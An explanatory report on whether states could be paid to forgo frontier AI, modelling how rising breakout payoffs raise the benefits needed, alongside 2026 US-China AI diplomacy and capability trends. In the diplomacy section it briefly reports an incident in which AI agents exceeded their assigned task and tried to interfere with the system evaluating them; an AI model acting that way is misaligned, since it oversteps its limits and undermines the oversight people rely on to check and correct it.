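# Rising payoffs from AI breakout and the benefits needed to match them

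## What is the bargain, and why might its price rise?

Under some proposals for governing artificial intelligence, a state agrees not to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems of the day, and a more advanced state rewards it for as long as it keeps that promise. Suppose that a country with good engineers and a modest stock of advanced chips promises to train no model above an agreed size. In return, the more advanced state gives the country's hospitals, universities and companies access to its best models, rents it computing power below cost, and pays it money every year. These benefits stop if the country starts its own frontier programme.

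In such a bargain, the *recipient* is the country that forgoes frontier AI in return for rewards. The *provider* is the state or group of states that supplies the rewards, usually the technological leader because it has the most to give. The *benefit stream* is the series of rewards over the years. *Breakout* means leaving the agreement, openly or secretly, to develop frontier AI.

No world court or police force can make a powerful state honour a promise of this kind, so the bargain has to be a *self-enforcing agreement*, one that each party keeps because it is better off doing so. The recipient compares what it gets by complying with its *outside option*, what it would get by leaving. Here the outside option is mostly the *breakout payoff*, which is what the state expects to gain from breakout after accounting for its costs, its risks and the chance of failure. The recipient can repeat this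 comparison every year, and AI is changing fast, so rewards that were ample when the parties signed may seem too small five years later.

### What keeps a recipient in

The *incentive constraint* is the condition that complying is worth at least as much as breaking out, at every date. Checking it means comparing a stream of yearly benefits with a single large gain, which requires a *discount factor*. This is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a party puts on a benefit one period later relative to the same benefit now. At a discount factor of 0.9, a benefit of 10 next year counts for 9 today, and a benefit of 10 the year after counts for 8.1. An impatient government has a lower discount factor, and a government that expects to lose office soon is likely to be impatient.

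Take a breakout worth 100, with all its later gains rolled into that one figure, and assume for the moment that nothing ever changes. A benefit of 10 a year, starting now, is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 and so on, and the endless sum comes to 100. So a recipient with a discount factor of 0.9 needs 10 a year to stay in. In symbols, if b is the yearly benefit, δ the discount factor and B the breakout payoff, the recipient complies when

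b / (1 − δ) ≥ B, or equivalently b ≥ (1 − δ) × B.

Greater patience lowers the annual benefit needed to match the same breakout, from 20 at a discount factor of 0.8 to 5 at 0.95.

The figure of 10 is also what the recipient loses by waiting a year. If it delays a breakout worth 100 until next year, it values that breakout at 90 today, and this year's benefit exactly makes up the difference. Next year it faces the same choice with the same numbers. So if payoffs never change, a bargain that is good enough on the first day stays good enough.

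The calculation assumes that the provider notices a breakout at once and stops providing the benefit. If the recipient can cheat for a year before the provider finds out, and collect that year's benefit too, the required amount rises from 10 to about 11.1. With two years of undetected cheating, it rises to about 12.3. The units also measure value as the recipient's government sees it, and a government that wants frontier AI for its security or standing may consider no sum of money equal to 100.

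### Why the price may move

The breakout payoff depends on several quantities that can change separately. If frontier AI is worth 300 to the recipient, an attempt to build it succeeds half the time, and money spent, sanctions and lost goodwill subtract 50 whether or not it succeeds, the payoff is 300 × 0.5 − 50 = 100. The table shows the yearly benefit the recipient would need after a lasting change in one of these numbers, with the discount factor still at 0.9.

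| Change | Breakout payoff | Benefit needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 × 0.5 − 50 = 100 | 10 |
| The prize doubles | 600 × 0.5 − 50 = 250 | 25 |
| The cost halves | 300 × 0.5 − 25 = 125 | 12.5 |
| The chance of success rises to 0.6 | 300 × 0.6 − 50 = 130 | 13 |

When the payoff from breakout doubles, the benefit needed to match it rises by a factor of two and a half, because the downside of attempting it does not double too. A benefit that only doubled with the value of AI would therefore be too small. This assumes that the payoff jumps once and then stays constant. If it keeps rising without limit, no fixed benefit is large enough.

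The payoff from AI breakout grows if more capable systems bring more wealth or military power to whoever controls them. US President Donald Trump gave reporters in Ireland an extreme version of this view in September 2026, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Trump was defending the American lead, not discussing a benefit bargain. Still, a recipient government that agreed with him would demand very large benefits for staying out, and might not accept any offer.

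Breakout gets easier when chips improve, when training methods spread, or when the recipient's own industry no longer depends on the provider. In July 2026, Asia Times reported a consensus on the Chinese side that further American curbs would only push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency. State media and commentators have obvious reasons to say so, but if they are right, curbs that make breakout harder this year could make it easier some years later.

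The benefits can also lose value while the payoff from breakout stays the same. Access to a model is worth less once a better one appears, and a supply of chips is worth less to a state that can make its own. Chip sales to China may be an example. Washington lets China buy, under licence, the H200, a second-tier AI chip from the American company Nvidia. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent remarked on "a paucity of orders" for it and attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, though he thought Chinese makers were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending his administration's chip policy, so his explanation deserves some caution. If he is right, though, Chinese buyers are passing up a better product to avoid depending on the supplier, which suggests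 that a benefit can be worth less to a recipient than its market price.

### Asymmetric bargains and mutual pauses

In an *asymmetric bargain*, the leader keeps developing AI and the recipient does not. The country with the modest stock of chips has this kind of bargain. In a *mutual pause*, the leader and its rival both stop advancing. The temptation to break out can grow under either arrangement, but for different reasons.

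Under an asymmetric bargain, the leader keeps advancing the frontier, and each new model gives the recipient a better idea of what it has given up, so the payoff from breakout grows. But the recipient also falls further behind. Its chance of catching up may shrink, and a leader with stronger AI may be better at detecting or frustrating the attempt. It is not obvious which effect is larger. A state that wants frontier AI for its economy could find breakout more attractive every year, since even a late and second-rate programme would be worth something. A state that wants military parity might see its opportunity closing and so have a reason to leave the bargain early. The leader's progress does help in one way, by giving the provider more to share.

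In a mutual pause, the best existing systems stay as they are, so a state that secretly resumes work could pull ahead of its rival with even a modest advance. If chips keep getting better and cheaper in the meantime, that advance takes less money and less time with each year of the pause. Each side benefits from the other's restraint and from avoiding whatever dangers the next systems would have brought. There is no provider in the ordinary sense, and neither side can simply increase these benefits when the temptation to resume work rises. The pause lasts only while both states have more to gain from keeping it than from breaking it.

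The rivals' distrust of each other makes this harder. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), a commentary in Fortune, describes two cases. If American laboratories slow down while China continues at full speed, Washington may lose a strategic advantage. If Beijing holds back its developers while believing that American laboratories are advancing in secret, it has every reason to defect. Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who used to chair Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that the two governments agree in advance to slow or stop specified development work when certain warning signs appear, such as rapid growth in the AI research that AI does on its own, or unusual jumps in the use of computing power. The aim is to make cheating easy enough to detect, and damaging enough to the cheater, that complying becomes the rational choice. In the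 table's terms, this lowers the chance that a breakout succeeds and raises its cost, but adds nothing to the benefits.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments have so far adopted neither kind of agreement. But the idea of a slowdown reached the centre of American politics in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee, quit Anthropic and warned of a race to build AI that can improve itself. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier". Wagman recounts that Amodei cited how fast AI was accelerating its own development, and an incident in which AI agents went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. He proposed that companies act internally first, that companies and governments then act together, and that the effort finally extend to the whole world, including China. His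 practical suggestions included placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed with him.

Trump pushed back against calls for AI safety rules three times in three days, according to Scribner (2026) in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. On the day of his Washington summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

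The U.S. and Chinese governments were nonetheless talking. They had agreed in May to hold a dialogue on AI, as the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026), and they held the first session shortly before the September summit (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). The summit produced a plan for further meetings, called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. A week later Trump again rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology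 companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

Trump's public statements about AI changed in November. He and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the official Chinese account, Xi asked for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and said that it must always remain under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). The next day he told reporters that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) presents that quotation alongside China's record of the meeting, which is short and adds little detail.

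Bessent supplied the one concrete item, that no major military operation should start without a human involved. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Even if both sides follow it, the rule limits only how they use AI, not which systems they build, so neither has given up anything it could regain through a breakout. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce runs until January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

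No government is publicly known to have offered another state benefits in return for forgoing frontier AI. The closest dealings have exchanged AI chips for minerals. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that around the May summit, the United States eased some export controls on AI chips, including the H200, while China suspended its export controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November. In mid-November, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. These controls make frontier AI more expensive for China to build, but there is no known offer to lift them in return for restraint.

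China is meanwhile supplying AI to other countries. Asia Times reported that China announced AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July. Roytburg describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, which users can run and adapt themselves. A state that can already get capable models from China has less reason to accept a future American offer that requires it to give something up for access to American models.

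Some American policy specialists would keep such trades out of the talks with China. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the talks should remain a modest exchange of technical best practices, unlike an arms-control negotiation, and should exclude export controls and access to American models. Those are two of the main things the United States could offer as a provider.

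## Is the payoff from breakout growing, and how fast?

In the earlier example, the breakout payoff was a prize of 300 times an even chance of success, minus 50 in costs. The available evidence concerns smaller pieces than that, so it helps to write the payoff out more fully:

breakout payoff = chance of success × (economic value + military and political advantage) − cost of the attempt − expected harm.

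Expected harm, which was left out of the example, is the damage a state would suffer if its own AI caused an accident or escaped control. The formula is still crude, because even a failed programme leaves behind engineers and data centres that are worth something. A single growth rate cannot describe all of these terms, because economic value is rising fast, military advantage has no agreed unit, and the chance of success could be rising or falling.

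### Economic value

Revenue is the most direct evidence of what AI is worth to the people who use it. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds together the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning their recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew from $30 billion to $105 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

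Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Most of that rise came early. Euronews' *Anthropic revenue jumps 46% ahead of $2 trillion IPO bid* (2026) gives a preliminary third-quarter figure of $16.8 billion, up 46% from the previous quarter. Together with the company's nine-month total, this implies revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.5 billion in the second, so growth slowed after revenue more than doubled in the spring. Run-rate growth slowed too. The run rate had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, and it was $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). At that pace, revenue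 would grow about 2.4-fold in a year. A shortage of computing power could explain some of the slowdown, so the slowdown doesn't prove that demand is weakening. Estimates of Anthropic's annual growth range from about twofold to twelvefold, depending on which months one extrapolates.

Tests of paid work also point to a steep rise. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model, released in November 2026, scored 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best competitor in the comparison. The score cannot repeat this sixteenfold rise in thirteen months because it is capped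 at 100%, but the economic value of the work could keep growing long after the score levels off.

Revenue lags behind what AI models can already do. You and Bye expect that it would keep growing for a while even if model progress stopped tomorrow, because existing models would still be reaching new users. Revenue also doesn't measure how much customers gain. EconoTimes reports that about 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million in the year to September, but that money is a cost to them, and some may be paying for gains they expect but have not yet had.

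If a recipient gets access to the provider's models by complying, better models raise both the payoff from breakout and the value of complying, though not necessarily by the same amount. Access does not give the recipient the profit from selling frontier AI, or protect it from a supplier that might cut it off.

### Military and political advantage

Cybersecurity tests are the closest public measure of military usefulness. Between versions 5.1 and 5.2, Anthropic's restricted Mythos models improved from 61.7% to 76.3% on a test of cyber operations, and from 78.3% to 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws. These scores measure skill at set tasks, but military advantage also depends on what the other side has. If defenders improve as fast as attackers, a state could get a much better system without becoming more powerful.

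For military uses, ordinary model access is a poor substitute for breakout. Fable 5.2, the version on general sale, has safeguards that send many cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models. Anthropic says this is because of the risk of large cyberattacks and bioweapons. Only approved users can apply for fuller cyber capabilities. A recipient that wants those capabilities for its armed forces would need its own model or a provider that trusts it a great deal. So if AI's military usefulness is growing, that raises the payoff from breakout but adds little to the value of ordinary model access.

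Political advantage is even harder to measure because it has no market price. A state with its own frontier models can supply other countries, as China is trying to do through its AI partnerships, and so gain influence over them. It also has a stronger claim to a say in any international rules. Both advantages probably matter more as other countries come to rely on AI.

### Chance of success and cost of the attempt

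These two terms depend heavily on what the recipient is trying to build. Reaching a level of AI that others reached a few years ago takes less and less computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that better training methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that once needed 1,000 chips would need about 44 of the same chips three years later. The 95% interval is wide, from five to fourteen months, and at the slow end the run would still need about 170 chips.

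A more recent experiment suggests a rate near the slow end of the range. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, so the required computing power halved every thirteen months. The results may not carry over to models of frontier size. Because the methods and data were public, a recipient could have had all of these gains without stealing anything.

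Reaching the AI frontier is getting more expensive. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has signed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from October 2026, and the company expects the total due to reach $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That means an average of about $117 billion a year after the first twelve months, before any new contracts. Chips also deliver more computation per dollar over time, so computing power should grow faster than spending. A recipient trying to match one such company would need a budget larger than most countries' defence spending.

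So breakout is getting easier for a state that would settle for AI that used to be at the frontier, but it may be getting harder for a state that must match a leader that is still advancing.

Expected harm reduces the payoff and probably grows with capability, but there is no reliable way to price it. According to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic warns in its stock market filing that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe.

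### Whether capability is speeding up

The strongest recent evidence of acceleration comes from pretraining, the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Perplexity expresses the same quantity in another way. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed this measure as a common yardstick for AI companies and published the record of OpenAI, where he is chief scientist, using test text from OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while newer models are below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

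In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to that range would take around three years at the old pace and about half a year at the new one.

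Sources disagree on how long the new pace will last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then dropped sharply. He reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but the test set is small. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the sevenfold figure is high in good part because the earlier period was slow. This explanation seems at least as plausible as a lasting change of pace, and we cannot tell which is right from one company's data.

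Models also improve after pretraining. Reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers and actions, can make it far more capable without changing its loss (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). The effect also appears in models from outside the big American companies. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* studied models whose trained parameters anyone can download, and found that with loss held constant, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of such models. If that result holds more widely, a recipient that promised only to limit pretraining would keep a good part of its ability to advance.

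Broader indices of capability show an earlier and smaller speed-up. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and the best score on it grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI also compared four measures of progress and found no acceleration on one of them, a set of unusual programming problems. Models get only five attempts at these problems and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on that kind of work.

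Companies also differ in ways the index doesn't show. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that has continued into late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that OpenAI's and Anthropic's pace each doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic made the same improvement later, and the industry has not begun to accelerate repeatedly.

Loss shows a break in 2026, but the broad indices do not. METR's researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Alternatively, measurement may be getting worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure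 even as they improve.

### From capability scores to strategic value

A government could not work out what breakout is worth from a capability score alone, even one that measured capability perfectly. Claude Fable 5.2 does more than twice as well as 5.1 on the Remote Labor Index. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, the score rose from 65.6% to 74.2%, and on a test of computer use it rose from 83.5% to 89.3%. Depending on the test, someone who treated these scores as measures of strategic value could conclude that this value had more than doubled or had hardly changed. A one-point gain on any of these tests does not correspond to a fixed amount of money or military power.

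Tests also favour work that a computer can mark, and real work is messier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The best estimate for September 2026 was almost 27 hours, while Naam's ratios imply internal figures of roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The benchmark figures are partly extrapolated from Epoch AI's index, which may not be suited to this purpose.

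Errors in the underlying human timings look too small to explain such a gap. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that these errors could shift METR's estimates of task length by a factor of about 2.3 either way, but changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%. The tests may therefore be a better guide to how fast AI is improving than to how much it can already do, although Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure is also growing more slowly.

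A government deciding whether to break out cares more about what breakout will be worth when its programme is finished than about what it is worth today. If the programme takes three years, a state deciding now needs an estimate for 2029. Investors face a similar problem. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to media reports cited by The Straits Times. That is 19 to 25 times its run rate in October, which makes sense only if profits grow enormously. Investors can sell their shares if they change their minds, but a state that expects to lose its chance to catch up may feel it must act before the value is proven.

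This makes the payoff sensitive to news. When OpenAI published its loss record in November, a foreign ministry that believed the seven-times figure would have had reason to revise its estimate of the payoff, even though no model became more capable that day.

### Three shapes the payoff could take

The table follows an imaginary payoff that starts at 10 and reaches 76 after five years by three routes.

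| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth of 50% a year | 10 | 15 | 23 | 34 | 51 | 76 |
| Acceleration, then a plateau | 10 | 15 | 30 | 60 | 72 | 76 |
| Sudden jump at a threshold | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 76 |

Growth in Epoch AI's index sped up in 2024, and AI revenue has grown unevenly. A payoff from breakout that tracked either of them would not have risen at a constant rate.

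It is much harder to tell whether an acceleration will end. In year three of the middle row, an observer has just seen the payoff double twice and might forecast 240 for year five, more than three times the true figure. The difficulty is partly mathematical. On a standard S-curve that starts at 10 and at first almost doubles each year, the payoff after t years is

K / (1 + (K/10 − 1) × 2^(−t)),

where K is the ceiling. With a ceiling of 1,000 the payoff after three years is 75, and with a ceiling of 10,000 it is 79. No measure of AI's value is precise enough to separate those two numbers. After seven years they are 564 and 1,136.

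AI revenue may grow in a series of such curves, according to You and Bye, each beginning when models become good enough for a new use. ChatGPT and GPT-4 started one, taking OpenAI from at most tens of millions of dollars a year to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023. Coding agents may have started another around the end of 2025. Anthropic's slower third quarter could be the top of the coding curve, and a model that could run large projects might begin the next. Because existing models take time to spread through the economy, the payoff could keep rising for years after capability levels off.

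Those episodes are evidence that steady technical improvement can produce abrupt gains in value. But those gains were commercial, and other companies soon had similar products. Crossing a decisive threshold would be different in kind. For example, AI might let one state disable a rival's weapons or improve its own systems faster than anyone could follow. No such event has happened so far, but smooth curves don't rule one out. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. If so, a government cannot use a loss curve to determine where a decisive threshold lies, or whether there is one.

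The possibility of a jump can still raise the expected payoff before any jump happens. Suppose a government thinks the programme it is considering has a 5% chance of reaching a decisive threshold, and values that outcome at 2,000. That chance adds 100 to the expected payoff. If the government raises its estimate to 10% after a new forecast, the expected payoff rises by another 100 without any change in the technology.

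## How fast must benefits grow to match the temptation?

When nothing changed from year to year, a recipient with a breakout payoff of 100 needed benefits of 10 a year to stay. If the payoff changes over time, the recipient also has to consider leaving later, when breakout may be worth more or less than it is today. The benefits the provider must provide then depend on how fast the payoff changes and for how long. The numbers below are illustrations in the same arbitrary units, not estimates for any real state.

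### The cheapest stream

Let D(t) be the breakout payoff in year t and d the discount factor (B and δ in the earlier formula). Let V(t) be the value, seen from year t, of all the benefits still to come, including that year's. The incentive constraint is then

V(t) ≥ D(t) in every year t.

V(t) consists of this year's benefit, b(t), plus the discounted value of everything after it, d × V(t+1). The provider pays least if it keeps the recipient exactly indifferent each year, so that V(t) = D(t) now and V(t+1) = D(t+1) next year. Substituting gives the cheapest benefit:

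b(t) = D(t) − d × D(t+1).

With d = 0.9 and D(0) = 100, matching a constant payoff again takes a benefit of 10 a year. If the payoff grows 5% a year, the first benefit required is 100 − 0.9 × 105 = 5.5, and the required benefit then rises 5% a year.

| Yearly change in breakout payoff | First benefit | Benefit in year 30 | Share of today's value due in year 10 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5% | 14.5 | 3.1 | 21% |
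| 0 | 10 | 10 | 35% |
| +5% | 5.5 | 23.8 | 57% |
| +10% | 1 | 17.4 | 90% |

A growing temptation needs a smaller benefit at first because the recipient also counts the larger benefits promised later. It accepts 5.5 this year because, if it stays, it will start next year with benefits worth 105 ahead of it, which it values at 94.5 today. The provider still provides the same value overall, since all four streams are worth 100 today, but it provides more of it later. The recipient also has to believe the promises. If it expected the benefit to stay at 5.5 forever, the stream would be worth only 55 and it would leave at once.

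A shrinking payoff has the opposite effect. A state whose chance of catching up shrinks by 5% a year needs benefits of 14.5 now, because next year's benefits only have to match a breakout worth 95. So a state whose opportunity is closing can need more this year than one whose opportunity is growing.

### Growth faster than the discount rate

If the payoff grows 11.1% a year, the formula gives a benefit of 100 − 0.9 × 111.1, which is about zero. Taken literally, this means the provider could keep the recipient from breaking out forever by always promising more next year and never delivering anything. No sensible recipient would accept that, so the formula fails at this growth rate.

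In year t, the remaining benefits must be worth at least the breakout payoff D(t), which is equivalent to d^t × D(t) today, where d is the annual discount factor. If the recipient never pays the provider, the whole stream of benefits must be worth at least that much today, for every t. If the payoff grows 20% a year, this minimum is 216 for year 10 and 466 for year 20, and it keeps rising. No stream of finite value is enough if the payoff grows forever at a rate of 1/d − 1 or more, which is 11.1% a year here.

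The limit is 25% a year for an impatient government with a discount factor of 0.8, but only 5.3% for a patient one with a discount factor of 0.95. If the breakout payoff is constant, the patient government needs smaller benefits to keep it from breaking out. If the payoff grows 10% a year without end, the provider can deter the impatient government with a first benefit of 12, but it cannot deter the patient one at all, because that government gives too much weight to the very large payoff it could get by breaking out later.

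When the breakout payoff grows this fast, a recipient would wait even without any benefits. A breakout worth 100 today and 150 next year is worth 135 today to a recipient that waits. The recipient may take the benefits now and leave later, when the growth slows or the opportunity looks likely to close. Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2015) describe a similar "take-the-money-and-run" strategy, in which a seller trades on good terms at the start of a contract and then breaches it. In their model the strategy becomes less attractive over time, but with a fast-growing breakout payoff it becomes more attractive, so a few years of perfect compliance would be weak evidence that the bargain was working.

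No payoff can grow 50% a year forever, though AI companies' revenue has recently grown faster than that. A more realistic case is fast growth followed by a plateau. Suppose the payoff grows 50% a year for five years and then stays at 759. From year five, the recipient needs benefits of about 76 a year, a stream worth 448 today. The promise of those benefits is also enough to keep the recipient from breaking out during the first five years, even if it receives nothing in that time. The table varies the growth rate and the length of the boom.

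| Growth before the plateau | Benefit needed each year from then on | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for 5 years | 25 | 147 |
| 20% for 10 years | 62 | 216 |
| 50% for 5 years | 76 | 448 |
| 50% for 10 years | 577 | 2,011 |

The provider promises 448 to prevent a breakout that is worth only 100 today, because the recipient could wait for a larger one. In principle, the recipient could pay the provider the difference of 348 in advance. *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment* (MacLeod and Malcomson, 1989) treats an entry fee or a bond this way, as a negative wage, but its model assumes that someone enforces such payments. A state that paid to join a restraint agreement would need a very good reason to trust whoever held the money.

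If everyone can foresee how the payoff from breakout will rise, the route it takes matters less than the level where it stops. If the hypothetical payoff that rose from 10 to 76 by three routes then stayed at 76, the promised benefits would have to be worth about 47 today on the accelerating route and about 45 on the other two. An unexpected jump is much more dangerous, because the benefits have to rise just as suddenly.

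### Benefits that lag behind

Suppose instead that the provider starts generously and then falls behind. Benefits begin at 20, twice what a constant payoff requires, and grow 5% a year. At first the stream is worth 20 / (1 − 0.9 × 1.05), or about 364, which is 3.6 times the payoff. If the payoff grows 50% a year, it overtakes the remaining benefits after

ln(3.64) / ln(1.5 / 1.05) = 3.6 years.

If it grows 20% a year, it overtakes them after 9.7 years.

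Doubling every benefit adds only 1.9 years in the first case and 5.2 in the second. A one-off increase of any size adds a fixed number of years, because the payoff still grows faster than the benefits. Raising the benefits' growth rate helps more, even for the same money. If the payoff grows 20% a year, a benefit worth 2,000 today that starts at 20 a year and grows 10% a year can match it for 34 years. For the same 2,000, a provider could offer a benefit that starts at 110 a year and grows 5%, but that would match the payoff for only 22 years. The benefit that starts smaller works for longer because more of its value is still unpaid when the temptation is large, but this also means that the recipient has to trust the provider for longer.

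When they sign the bargain, both the recipient and the provider can calculate when leaving will become worth more to the recipient than staying for good. The recipient may stay for a while after that date if the payoff from leaving is still growing fast. But if both sides expect the bargain to fail in year four, promises of benefits after year four no longer influence either of them, and the bargain may fail sooner.

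### The joint surplus

So far the provider has been willing to pay whatever the recipient needs. In practice it will pay no more than restraint is worth to it. The *joint surplus* is the total gain to all parties from continued restraint. Call it J(t), the value to provider and recipient together of continued restraint from year t on, over and above what the provider would have if the bargain collapsed. If a benefit costs the provider as much as it is worth to the recipient, the provider stays only while V(t) is no larger than J(t). The recipient stays only while V(t) is at least D(t). Both hold only if

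D(t) ≤ V(t) ≤ J(t).

If D(t) is larger than J(t) in any year, no value of V(t) fits between them, and moving payments earlier or later cannot help. The economist Debraj Ray's (2002) definition of a self-enforcing sequence likewise requires that, at every date, neither the party being paid nor the party paying would do better by leaving.

Suppose restraint is worth 20 a year to the provider, or 200 in all, and nothing directly to the recipient. A constant breakout payoff of 100 easily passes the test. If the payoff instead grows 5% a year, it exceeds 200 after 14.2 years and the bargain fails, even though the smallest sufficient benefit that year is only about 11. Comparing 11 with 20 for that year alone misses the problem, because 11 is enough only if the recipient is promised larger benefits later, some of them well above 20 a year. A provider that looked ahead would see that it would never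 provide those larger benefits.

MacLeod and Malcomson reached the same kind of test for employment when no court can check how well someone has worked. A self-enforcing contract is possible only if the firm and worker together gain enough more by continuing than by separating. If this surplus is large enough, some contract can support any division of it. MacLeod and Malcomson also found that bonds and severance pay don't widen the range of what the two sides can achieve. Similarly, scheduling in a restraint agreement can move the surplus between the parties and between years, but cannot create it.

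The surplus, meaning the provider's loss from a breakout minus the recipient's gain, may grow along with the temptation. More capable AI makes a breakout more valuable to the recipient, and it may also make that breakout more damaging to the provider. The surplus grows only if the provider's loss grows faster than the recipient's gain. If a breakout only moved wealth and influence from one state to the other, the loss would equal the gain and there would be no surplus. The money wasted on a race and the danger of an accident add to the surplus, while any new wealth that a second frontier programme would create for its owner reduces it.

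The provider could also pass the test by asking other states that would lose from a breakout to contribute, or by offering benefits that cost it less than they are worth to the recipient. Access to an existing AI model might be one such benefit. If every benefit cost the provider half its value, the provider could supply benefits worth 400 for the same 200, and at 5% growth it would reach its limit about 14 years later.

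### Temporary booms and lasting growth

Economists have studied a similar temptation in cartels, groups of firms that keep prices high without an enforceable contract. Each firm can cheat by undercutting the others and taking their customers. The others then start a price war, which destroys every firm's profits.

In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984), demand varies at random, so a good year doesn't help predict the next one. In a boom, a firm that undercuts the cartel can take more sales than usual, but the price war that punishes it comes later, in average conditions, and costs it no more than usual. The cartel therefore lowers its own price during the boom to reduce the temptation to cheat.

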